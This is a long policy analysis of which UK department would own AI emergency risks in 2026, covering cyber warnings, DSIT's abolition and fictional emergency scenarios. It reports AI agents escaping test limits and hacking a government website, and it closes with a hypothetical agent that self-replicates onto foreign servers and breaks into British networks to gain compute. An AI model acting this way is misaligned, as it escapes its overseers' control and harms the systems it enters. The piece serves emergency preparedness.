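Ministers worked together much more easily on cyber attacks. On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis wrote an open letter to business leaders. Anthropic, an American AI company, had announced a model called Mythos the week before. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) reported that AISI had found Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. AISI also thought that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight.

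They warned that AI could now do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. They advised businesses to take the usual precautions, which still work against attacks that use AI. Boards should discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to a serious incident. Companies should obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free warnings.

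The letterhead describes Jarvis as a Cabinet Office minister, but he signed as Security Minister for both the Cabinet Office and the Home Office, so two signatures covered all three departments. His dual role probably makes coordination easier, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which department he is speaking for.

About a week later, the warning reached some operators of essential services through ordinary sector regulation, when Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to those it oversees. Its *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications* cited the ministers' letter and told the companies to keep investing in their defences. It described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses than earlier models, which is milder than the ministers' "substantially". The two letters may refer to different parts of AISI's evaluation,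 but a company that received both could reasonably have been unsure how worried to be.

Jarvis raised the subject again later that month at CYBERUK, a government cyber security conference. Health Tech World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026) reports that he asked leading AI companies to help build defences that can find and fix weaknesses automatically. DSIT leads the government's relations with the technology industry, so the Security Minister was working in DSIT's field, though there is no sign that DSIT objected.

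In this episode, the departments' overlapping remits worked quite well. AISI discovered a danger, ministers from the relevant departments publicised it together, and a regulator passed the warning on to the companies concerned. But this was a warning, and the departments had time to agree on its wording. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses how to protect themselves but did not explain which department would lead if thousands of businesses failed to do so at once.

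### The missing information and the missing powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had pointed out two practical obstacles for any department that took on the job, the first being a lack of information about AI incidents. The think tank published a paper on reporting such incidents shortly before the July 2024 general election, as reported in Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident*. Aviation and medicine have systems for reporting and investigating failures, but the UK had no effective equivalent for AI, even though news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014.

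Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* said that DSIT therefore had no central, up-to-date picture of what was going wrong. Some regulators would receive reports about their own sectors, but they were unlikely to catch new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. The paper said DSIT could miss, for example, a flawed system that wrongly cut off people's benefits, an attempt to use a model in developing a biological weapon, or an AI agent acting against its user's intentions.

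He proposed that the government start small by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, asking regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and building a team in DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. The figure of 10,000 is hard to interpret by itself because news reports mix trivial failures with serious ones, but the argument does not depend on it. A risk owner that learns about failures from the newspapers will assess them late and miss any that journalists do not find. Even a carefully designed CAIRF register could have this problem.

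The second obstacle is a lack of legal powers. The Centre published *Preparing for AI security incidents* on 30 September 2025 (publications list, as copied in Longterm Wiki). The paper concluded that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied too heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. It argued that ministers should be able to make companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency (TIME).

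The Centre based its proposed framework on the government's approach to biological security. Gevao explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, that the framework would require the government to obtain information about threats, and would require companies and departments to manage known threats. Everyone would have to test the response regularly, with leading AI companies taking part. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The Centre wanted the government to publish a national AI security strategy too, partly so that the public could hold somebody to account for it.

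These proposals would help whichever department led. But if a model began to cause damage, even a minister with the right expertise and a good plan might only be able to ask its developer to switch it off. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act may be of little use against a company whose staff and computers are abroad. The Centre's own remedy could have the same weakness, since a British law can more easily block access to a model in Britain than shut down the model itself.

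In March 2026 Narayan promised to legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. The promise is relevant to the Centre's proposals, but Narayan did not mention them. Kendall had told MPs in December 2025 that she was considering action in specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". That approach leaves room for emergency powers or incident reporting, but ministers had committed to neither. In February 2026 the Centre said it was developing its own method for detecting and analysing worrying behaviour by autonomous systems, which is similar to the monitoring it had asked DSIT to do two years earlier.

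### Overlap, disagreement and silence

The public disagreements in these years were mostly between the government and outsiders, over legislation, emergency powers and the direction of AISI. The departments' statements show no contest between them for the lead on AI. Their remits overlapped, as is normal. On chemical weapons, for example, the Home Office leads on malicious releases, the Cabinet Office handles national preparedness, and AISI examines whether a model could help somebody make such a weapon. These are different jobs, and a handover between them could work if officials had arranged it beforehand.

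Ministers' silence about a task is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody had been given the task or only that ministers did not wish to discuss it. Comparing the known work on AI with the six duties in the 2023 list of lead departments shows where there is little public information.

| Duty of a lead department | Public evidence of who did it for AI before July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | AISI and CAIRF in DSIT; MI5 and GCHQ on autonomous systems |
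| Assessment | CAIRF, through the AI Risk Register; no published scenario for loss of control |
| Prevention and mitigation | AISI with AI companies; the Home Office on crime and terrorism; regulators in their own sectors |
| Preparation | Existing leads for familiar emergencies; no named lead for loss of control |
| Response | COBR and existing leads; no named lead for a system that has escaped control |
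| Recovery | Existing leads for the sectors affected |

Most of the work specifically on AI is in the first three rows, partly because AISI is a research body and partly because the government planned for the effects of emergencies through arrangements that do not mention AI. Those arrangements are least suited to loss of control over AI.

### The case for DSIT, and its double role

Before the reorganisation, DSIT had the strongest claim under the Cabinet Office's usual test. It made the policy, kept the AI Risk Register and employed the people who understood the models. It also had agreements with leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so its officials would know whom to contact. AISI's control team studies how to control an unreliable system, expertise that neither of the other departments could quickly acquire. DSIT also had experience of emergencies as the lead department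 for telecommunications failures.

The strongest objection to DSIT's claim is that it was promoting the technology it would have to restrain. In 2025 DSIT described its purpose as "driving economic growth", improving the productivity of government and empowering citizens. Ministers wanted it to attract data centres, support British AI companies through a Sovereign AI Unit with about £500 million, and spread AI through public services. If AISI reported that a popular model was unsafe, the Technology Secretary might have to choose between restricting it and protecting investment, an important partnership and the government's own services, several of which could depend on that model.

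Ministers answered that safety and growth support each other, because people will not adopt technology they distrust. This is true over the long run but helps less in a crisis, when switching a system off causes immediate losses and the danger may still be uncertain.

However, Whitehall departments often support an industry while also owning its risks. Defra supports farming and also leads on animal disease, which may require it to slaughter farmers' herds. The energy department promotes new nuclear power and also owns the risks of civil nuclear accidents, but an independent nuclear regulator can overrule the industry without waiting for the department. AI had no such regulator, and AISI was still part of DSIT, which promoted the industry. In the January debate, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, called for AISI to have more autonomy and power, which would reduce the conflict between DSIT's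 two roles without moving the risk to another department.

The objection is also about DSIT's incentives, and its conduct over Mythos is evidence against that part. Its minister publicised an alarming finding about a model from a company the government had a partnership with. But a warning to buy better cyber security did that company very little harm. An order to withdraw the model would have been a harder test of whether DSIT would act against the company's interests.

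### The case for the Home Office

The Home Office could act faster than DSIT. It has experience of managing crises around the clock and close links with police and intelligence officers, who have legal powers to search premises, seize equipment and intercept messages. If criminals or terrorists used AI to cause an emergency, taking the lead away from the Home Office would only add confusion. Under the old central government manual, the Home Office would also have led at the start of an emergency if the cause was unclear and terrorism was possible. The first hours of an AI incident could easily look like an attack.

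Most of the Home Office's powers are aimed at people who have done something wrong, which weakens its claim to lead. When a system acts outside human direction, there may be no culprit. The offences in the Computer Misuse Act depend on what a person knew, intended or recklessly risked, and the developer of a misbehaving model might not meet any of these tests. The police could still help to secure a data centre or investigate a company, but the Home Office would rely on AISI for the main tasks of understanding the system, finding its copies and stopping them.

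A Home Office lead would also affect which AI risks the government examined in the years before an emergency. The department is organised around threats from people, so it would give most attention to misuse. It would have less reason to look into a badly designed system in a hospital, or a gradual handover of decisions to AI that became irreversible without anyone intending it.

### The case for the Cabinet Office

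If an AI emergency affected banks, hospitals and power companies at once, only the centre of government could make all the departments act together. The Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism of the health department also applies to DSIT, because a Technology Secretary has no more authority over the NHS than a Health Secretary has over schools. The Cabinet Office runs the committees that can bind every minister. It already keeps the NSRA, so it could test a loss of control scenario in the same way as any other risk. It also has no duty to promote the AI industry, as DSIT does, and has been less involved in building AI for public services since its digital teams left in 2024.

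However, the Cabinet Office had little technical knowledge and had been transferring it elsewhere. Jarvis referred the question about loss of control to DSIT's register, which suggests that his officials regarded the analysis as DSIT's work. If the Cabinet Office became the owner, it would have to either duplicate AISI or depend on it. Depending on AISI would leave DSIT in charge of the hardest part but with less responsibility for the result. Reviewers in 2022 had already found the load on the centre of government unsustainable.

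The Cabinet Office chooses lead departments, helps to test their plans and reports their failures to ministers. If it also owned AI risk, it would be checking its own work, and there would be no other department at the centre of government to complain if it neglected its plan.

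## The new register and the reorganisation of Whitehall, July to December 2026

On 14 July 2026, Keir Starmer's outgoing government published a new National Risk Register, which still listed AI as a chronic risk. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister on 20 July, broke up DSIT that month and moved AI strategy and AISI to the centre of government. This gave the Cabinet Office much of the technical knowledge it had lacked.

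### The register of 14 July

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out with a short guide for new readers. In the guide, the UK Government counts 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. It describes seven new ones:

- digital resilience failure, based on the global IT outage of July 2024
- disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
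- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- interference in the democratic process
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

Defence Online (2026) also reports seven new risks but includes a cyber attack on police systems, which would make eight. The official total fits seven better, because the previous edition had 89 risks and the government removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. If the police scenario is also new, officials probably merged or dropped another entry.

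The addition most relevant to AI is digital resilience failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a failure that shuts down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, finance and broadcasting. The guide's chart gives it a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years and a "significant" impact, one step below catastrophic. The article reports ranges around these estimates of 1% to above 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact.

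If many organisations relied on one AI model and it failed, the effects could be much like those of a digital resilience failure, so plans for that scenario would be useful. But the Cabinet Office said in 2025 that it co-leads preparation for risks with a catastrophic score. Digital resilience failure falls just short of that score on the central estimate, although it would affect nearly every sector.

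Officials scored the new cyber attacks lower. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each has a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. In the data centre scenario, attackers break into one or more data centres and steal customers' information. In the water scenario, they plant destructive software that leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months.

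The entry on democracy covers attacks on election systems, harassment of candidates, leaks of hacked documents and worsening online information. AI could contribute to all of these, but the guide mentions only its effect on cyber attacks. AI can automate these attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, also told Parliament when he presented the register that AI gave criminals new ways to attack.

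The guide gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It does not list AI among the new risks or those the government considers most significant, and its descriptions of both groups do not mention loss of control. This is strong evidence that the register has no entry for AI or loss of control, but not proof, because the guide is only a summary.

The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it carries out the NSRA, partly so that assessors consider several scenarios for a risk, and will apply the results from 2027. Officials could then add a digital resilience failure scenario in which the shared fault lies in an AI model, without creating a separate AI risk.

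### A year of emergencies with no AI incident

On the same day, the Cabinet Office published a progress report on the Resilience Action Plan. It placed AI under "Longer Term Challenges" and listed risks to the economy, jobs and social trust. It was most specific about deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings), which spread false news and could divide communities. Officials said they were continuing to "explore the challenges".

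They also listed emergencies from the previous year that the government had handled with COBR's support:

- drought and heatwaves in the summer of 2025
- the attack on a Manchester synagogue in October
- three storms in January 2026
- the conflict in the Middle East
- an outbreak of meningitis B in Kent
- a terrorist attack in Golders Green
- a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius in May
- record June temperatures

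None was an AI incident. The list gives only examples, and it omits the "several major cyber attacks" that the Security Minister mentioned in his foreword. It also ends in June, before OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July. It is therefore weak evidence of whether ministers would use COBR for an AI incident.

The government planned to test its readiness mostly for dangers other than AI. The largest exercise it announced was Operation Albiston Shadow, planned for 2027, in which ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse their response to hybrid attacks on the UK. The Cabinet Office had tried out its independent panels in December 2025, but the full programme will cover only the whole-system crises with the highest impact, so the panels would not consider an AI risk without a high impact score.

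### How Burnham divided DSIT

Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced the reorganisation on 21 July on the Prime Minister's behalf. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reports that the changes took effect that day where possible. Dame Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, leads the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which brought together Downing Street, a new base called No 10 North and the Cabinet Office teams that directly serve the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

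The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, is the best official account of the division. The Cabinet Office took on AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI. A new AI Taskforce in the OPMC, supported by a prime ministerial adviser, would drive the overall strategy. An enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took on telecommunications, online safety, disinformation and the Government Digital Service. The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on science. The government changed that department's official abbreviation to BIST on 27 July, though some reports call it DBIST.

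The table combines the fact sheet with the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), ministers' statements and press reports.

| Responsibility | Department from July 2026 | Ministers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AISI, public sector use of AI | Cabinet Office, with the AI Taskforce in the OPMC | Kanishka Narayan, under Louise Haigh | Official fact sheet |
| AI Risk Register | Probably the Cabinet Office | Not announced | Inference |
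| Sovereign AI Unit | BIST | Jonathan Reynolds; Narayan also has a post there | Statement to the Lords |
| Telecommunications, disinformation, Government Digital Service | DCMS | Lisa Nandy | Official fact sheet |
| Cyber security policy | DCMS | Baroness Lloyd, under Nandy | Press reports |
| Terrorism and crime that use AI | Home Office | Shabana Mahmood; Dan Jarvis | No change announced |

Narayan kept the AI brief, gained the right to attend Cabinet and now held posts in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. Haigh, as Minister for the Cabinet Office, was the senior minister in the department that housed AISI. Jarvis remained Security Minister in the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. Burnham dismissed Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, so no single Cabinet minister now answered for everything DSIT had done on AI.

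The government gave slightly different accounts of where AISI had gone. Baroness Anderson told peers it would be part of the OPMC, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, whereas the fact sheet puts it in the Cabinet Office. Both may be true, since the OPMC includes core parts of the Cabinet Office, but it is unclear whether AISI's staff report to Romeo's new office or to another part of the department.

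### Cyber security goes elsewhere

The fact sheet does not mention cyber security. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reports that cyber policy moved to DCMS and that Whitehall sources expected Lloyd to keep the brief she had held at DSIT. SC Media UK also places cyber security in DCMS. Responsibility for protecting the government's own systems probably moved to DCMS too, because DSIT (2026) had placed it inside the Government Digital Service.

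The Record describes this as the first separation of cyber policy from work on AI security. As a result, Lloyd, the minister steering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through the House of Lords, did not work in the department that studied AI models. The bill would extend regulation to data centres, set deadlines for essential services to report incidents and let ministers give companies directions on national security grounds. These powers are among the most useful a department could have in an emergency caused by AI.

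There were also practical reasons for putting cyber security in DCMS. The department now had telecommunications and the government's digital staff, both of which need daily protection from ordinary attacks. Keeping Lloyd in charge of the bill avoided delay, since detailed scrutiny was due to begin in September.

### What the move did for the case for a Cabinet Office lead

The Cabinet Office could now answer one of the main objections to its leading on AI, that it would depend on another department's experts, because it had the researchers who test advanced models. It also ran COBR and kept the NSRA. Its claim to lead was much stronger than before under its own rule, which favours the department with primary policy responsibility.

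However, it also took on DSIT's double role. According to the fact sheet, the AI Taskforce is meant to pursue AI's opportunities for growth and prosperity, and the Cabinet Office now leads on the use of AI across the civil service. Burnham separated AISI from the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, but Narayan has posts in both of their departments.

The Cabinet Office would also still be overseeing its own plan if it led on AI, unless it asked outsiders to do so.

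The reorganisation had critics from the start. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop argued that DSIT was useful because it could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital work. She pointed out that neither of Narayan's departments had the Government Digital Service, which includes the team that builds AI tools for public services. She wanted Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities and warned of confusion if he did not.

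Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer worried about delay, told the Lords that a new organisation takes about 12 months to settle, which he thought equivalent to three generations of advanced AI models. Anderson replied that AI would now have a dedicated minister attending Cabinet. That gives AI stronger representation among ministers, but it does not establish which officials would run the response to an emergency.

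### The AI Risk Register and the list of leads

The fact sheet also omits the AI Risk Register and CAIRF, the DSIT team that kept it. They probably moved with AI strategy, which would put the register in the same department as the NSRA. If the Cabinet Office now keeps both, a minister can no longer answer questions about loss of control by pointing to another department's register, as Jarvis did in February. Officials can also more easily turn an entry in one register into a scenario in the other. There is no public confirmation that the register has moved or that any entry has been used in this way.

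On 17 December 2025 the government announced that responsibility for severe space weather, which can damage satellites and power networks, had passed from the energy department to DSIT. It made no similar announcement about loss of control over AI when it abolished DSIT seven months later. The fact sheet does not say who took over severe space weather either, so the omission is not limited to AI.

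Telecommunications is simpler, because DSIT was the lead department for telecommunications failures in the 2023 list and DCMS now makes the policy. Under the usual rule, the lead should have moved to DCMS too. For disinformation, RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* describes DCMS as the lead, and Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* includes "information resilience" in the brief of Ian Murray, a DCMS minister. That would give DCMS an obvious role in dealing with AI-made falsehoods during an election, though the department that leads on a policy does not necessarily lead in an emergency.

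The government updated the web page for its list of lead departments on 26 November, four months after DSIT ceased to exist. It is unclear whether the update reassigned DSIT's entries or gave AI its own row.

### The guidance on what lead departments must do

On the same day in November, the Cabinet Office published the LGD Expectations, its guidance for lead departments. It had first promised to publish them by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Dame Angela Eagle, then a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs that they would appear that year. Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026) records her saying that the NSRA "embeds clear accountability" for lead departments across all risks. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) treated the guidance as an immediate priority, with a deadline of October to December.

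In July the Cabinet Office had said that the guidance would explain how lead departments should carry out their responsibilities, and give more detail on how other departments and the Cabinet Office should support them. This could reduce the confusion over co-leadership, but it is not established whether the guidance does so or whether it mentions AI.

Even very good guidance would have a limited effect on AI risks. A department that already owns a risk can use the guidance to improve its plans, and MPs can use it to judge the results. But MPs need to know which department to judge, and the government had not publicly named one for loss of control of AI.

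### Statements on AI in the autumn

On 7 September the government published an update on its AI policy that listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a regulator could inspect companies and order changes before an emergency, as the nuclear regulator does. A department would still have to write the national plan and answer to Parliament for the emergency response.

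Narayan announced measures on 12 October, in his first speech since joining Cabinet. He was responding partly to an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website and accessed private data. He said a breach of Britain's own defences was "likely, if not inevitable", as quoted in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

Most of the measures concerned cyber defence. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government would extend two pilots that had used advanced AI to find weaknesses in its systems and helped fix more than a thousand of them. The government would also consider strengthening the cyber bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* adds that Jarvis would lead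 a programme across government to improve cyber defences. A minister from the Home Office and the Cabinet Office would therefore lead this part of the work, although DCMS was responsible for cyber policy.

Two measures dealt more directly with accidents. The Cabinet Office would examine how people could identify and report "near miss incidents", in which an AI system almost causes harm, and how to learn quickly from them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked DSIT for incident reporting two years earlier. The government was also working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

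The work on AI agents is the clearest public sign that officials were planning for a system that acts on its own, though in October 2026 they were still working out the response. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre could supply much of the expertise, but both are specialist bodies, and press reports of the speech do not name a lead department.

AISI also could not count on access to the models it would need to study. LBC reports that the White House had blocked UK access to the latest models from big American companies, then reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. AISI was testing them again by October. A department that owned the risk would need a way to study a dangerous model even if the US government objected, and there was no public plan for that.

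Burnham's government also rejected an emergency power to switch off AI models. Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language news report, says the Cabinet Office opposed calls for a "last resort" power over autonomous models. A spokesman argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it abroad, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe.

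He was right about the limits of a British ban, but the argument does not show that the power would be useless. If a model were damaging British hospitals through a service running in Britain, cutting off that service could reduce the harm even if the model kept running elsewhere. The answer came from the Cabinet Office, which evidently regarded emergency powers over AI as part of its responsibilities, as one would expect after the July changes.

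The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ also briefed the Cabinet on AI. Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, relaying a report in The Times, says that Sir Ken McCallum of MI5 told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the situation with the early stages of Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments saw warning signs and did too little. The briefing was part of a roughly annual threat review, and the intelligence chiefs did not report an imminent attack.

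### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 27 November a cyber attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, but regular payments continued. Three days later Burnham told senior MPs on the Liaison Committee that the attackers had used AI. He based this on the speed and nature of their activity, and said that officials had put "a well-rehearsed plan" into action (Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026)).

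The DWP worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to investigate the attack and restore services. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that Burnham told the DWP to commission an expert review and asked the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid assessment of cyber defences in every department. The article cautions that his statement about AI was an early assessment and that the investigation was not finished.

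Neither Burnham's reported remarks nor the published accounts of the response mention a COBR meeting, so it is unclear whether one took place. Officials may not have needed one, since only one department was affected and it could still pay people. The episode supports the government's view that AI often makes familiar kinds of emergency worse rather than creating new ones. The National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point about the wider rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, saying that attackers exploited old weaknesses but worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. A plan for an ordinary cyber attack was therefore useful to the DWP, though it would have been less useful against an AI system that no attacker controlled.

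AISI was concerned about that possibility. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, which he had the institute publish, it said it was highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham told the committee that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He called for an international agreement under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check their work. Britain would pursue the agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027.

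Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, its purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The committee could settle a dispute between the Cabinet Office, DCMS and the Home Office, or decide which of them should own loss of control. Downing Street did not say whether the committee had been asked to do either, or who would write and rehearse a plan between its meetings.

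## Who would lead in four kinds of AI emergency under the present rules

Burnham's new Cabinet committee could settle who owns each AI risk. Until it does, officials facing an AI emergency would have to rely on the general rules. Four cases with fictional events and timings show how far those rules would settle who leads, using the UK Government list of lead departments as it stood in August 2023 and the Amber Book of April 2025. How officials and ministers would apply the rules is inferred, as is the transfer of DSIT's entries to the departments that took over its policies. If the government added an entry for AI when it updated the list's web page in November 2026, some of the answers would change.

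### Payments and water fail on the same day

An unknown group uses AI agents to attack a card payments company and a water company in the English Midlands. At 7 a.m., shops across the country find they cannot take card payments. At 8 a.m., the water company's engineers can no longer monitor their pumps and treatment works, and half a million people's taps begin to run dry.

Different people notice each failure. Banks tell the Treasury, and the water company tells Defra. Local emergency services ring the local government ministry's 24-hour duty officer. Under the appendices to the UK government's Amber Book, that officer informs the lead department and, if necessary, the Cabinet Office. The National Cyber Security Centre would probably connect the two attacks first, because both companies would ask it for help. Before the government abolished DSIT, a witness told the House of Commons that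 the Centre leads on "response and co-ordination" while the Cabinet Office sets cyber policy and standards.

By 9 a.m. two departments are correctly in the lead, because the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services and Defra on disruption to water in England, whether or not the cause is a cyber attack. Having two leads hardly matters for a few hours, while the Treasury works with the banks and Defra with the water companies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, water companies can help one another and have plans for alternative supplies that put the most vulnerable people first.

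By noon the two emergencies are making each other worse. People who need bottled water cannot pay for it by card. The attackers' agents are now trying to get into other water companies' systems. The Treasury and Defra both want the same few cyber specialists, and neither can order the other to wait.

The disruption now shows several of the Amber Book's signs that COBR is needed, including effects that spread between sectors and a task beyond one department's powers. The Cabinet Office would recommend a meeting, and the Prime Minister's office would probably agree. But even in COBR, one department is supposed to lead and deal with the cause and the main effect. Neither department has much power over the cause, and they could argue for some time about which effect is the main one, since the payments failure reaches more people but the loss of water endangers health sooner.

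The Amber Book gives one example of an unclear lead, a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder. In that example one main problem replaces another, whereas this emergency has two from the start. If officials suspect terrorism, the Home Office leads the immediate operational response, which settles the question for a time. If the attackers seem to be ordinary criminals, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which department should lead, and takes the lead itself until he decides. The most likely result is that a Cabinet Office minister chairs COBR, each department looks after its own sector and the National Cyber Security Centre deals with the attackers.

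The Cabinet Office would lead the response, rather than just coordinate it, only if the consequences were catastrophic. The water failure could reach that level. In the guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government raised its impact rating for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic. It warns that an outage lasting weeks, or affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, could overwhelm the usual response and that officials might have to consider evacuating people. Yet the government rates a cyber attack on a water company as only moderate in the register, Infosecurity Magazine reports. If the Cabinet Office follows its 2025 policy strictly, it co-leads preparation for a loss of drinking water but not for a cyber attack on a water company, although people may be equally short of water in both. In an actual emergency, officials could sensibly use the plan for a loss of drinking water.

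The Treasury and Defra also lead the recovery, each in its own sector. Card payments might return that evening, while the water company could take months to recover. The department with the overall lead on the first day would therefore probably hand it to Defra within the week.

Each department can prepare well for its own half of this emergency. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure* (2023) lists separate scenarios for sectors such as electricity, telecommunications, transport, health and gas. A Treasury exercise based on one of them would test how banks restore payments, but not whether the last available team of specialists should go to a bank or a waterworks. The guide to the 2026 register advises infrastructure companies to consider several emergencies at once, such as the loss of both power and water, and departments would have to do the same together.

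### An outbreak that may be deliberate

A hospital in Leeds admits six people with the same severe pneumonia. Doctors cannot identify the cause and alert public health officials, who tell the health department. That department leads on infectious disease in England, so nobody has reason yet to question who is in charge.

On Tuesday afternoon police find laboratory equipment in a rented flat, along with a laptop on which somebody had asked an AI model how to grow a dangerous microbe. The tenant, one of the six patients, is unconscious. He may have planned an attack, or he may have been a reckless amateur who accidentally infected himself and his neighbours. The flat may also have nothing to do with the outbreak.

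Which department leads depends on which explanation is right, since the Home Office leads only if the release was malicious. Officials need not wait for proof, because the appendices to the Amber Book put the Home Office in charge of the immediate operational response "where terrorism is suspected". The appendices do not say how strong the suspicion must be, and the police might find evidence from a laptop convincing before the doctors did.

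By Tuesday evening the Home Office would probably be leading. The health department would still treat patients and trace their contacts, but the two departments would want different things. Detectives might want to keep the flat secret in case the tenant had accomplices, while doctors would want to publish its address so that visitors could come forward. COBR is well suited to settling such disputes because the minister who chairs it has to act for the whole government.

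Scientific evidence and intelligence about the cause would reach COBR separately. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), usually chaired by the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, could assess whether the microbe looked natural. The adviser can call a precautionary SAGE meeting before COBR opens, as happened in 2024 when bird flu spread among livestock in the United States. But SAGE does not handle intelligence, which goes through the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The scientists might therefore know about an unusual genetic sequence, and the intelligence officers about the tenant's messages, without either group knowing both until their advice came together in COBR.

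The lead could change again on Wednesday. If the tenant wakes and convinces detectives that he meant no harm, the outbreak would be reclassified as an accidental release and the health department would lead again. If the disease spreads across the country, it becomes a whole-system emergency and the Cabinet Office takes a leadership role whatever the cause. It could use the thresholds for that change in the internal pandemic plan. The Cabinet Office also reports that the government has held the country's largest ever pandemic exercise, so many of the people involved would have practised together.

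In Scotland, which government led would depend on the cause of the outbreak. Health is devolved, so the Scottish Government leads on a natural outbreak in Glasgow, but the UK Home Office leads on a malicious release there. As evidence about the cause changed, the lead could pass from the Scottish Government to the Home Office and back within two days.

The cause also determines which department leads recovery. In England, the health department leads after a natural or accidental outbreak, and Defra leads after a malicious release. Defra's role makes sense for a poison that contaminates soil, since it also leads the clean-up of the open environment after industrial accidents, but makes less sense for an infection that passes between people. The departments involved could agree a more suitable arrangement during the response, and for a long national crisis the Cabinet Office would normally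 set up a central team under a very senior official. But if investigators never established the cause, somebody would have to choose a recovery lead without knowing which entry applied.

The use of AI does not change who leads, but someone also has to find out what information the tenant got from the model and stop the model from providing it to others. Calling AISI on Tuesday evening would be an obvious step, since it knows the developers, but the entries for disease and malicious releases do not require anyone to do so.

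### An agent outside its developer's control

An American company loses control of an experimental AI agent. Without being told to, the agent copies itself to rented servers in a third country and begins to enter British computer systems, apparently to obtain more computing power.

| Time | Event | Lead under the published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 1 a.m. | The company discovers that the agent has escaped | No British lead; no British AI law requires the company to report it |
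| 6 a.m. | A hospital, a university and a government agency find intruders in their networks | Health department for the hospital; no entry fits the university; the Cabinet Office supports the agency |
| 10 a.m. | The National Cyber Security Centre links the three intrusions and suspects an organised group | As before, or the Home Office if officials suspect terrorism |
| 3 p.m. | The company contacts AISI, whose researchers recognise the agent | No entry fits; the Cabinet Office acts until the Prime Minister chooses a lead |
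| 6 p.m. | Ministers meet in COBR | The department the Prime Minister chooses |
| Following weeks | Organisations remove the agent from their systems | Existing leads for each sector; nobody named for the search for other copies |

For the first 14 hours, British officials have no reason to think of this as an AI emergency. They see break-ins and respond as they would to any others. Even then, the entry for disruption of government services is little help. For anything other entries do not cover, it provides only that the Cabinet Office would support a response.

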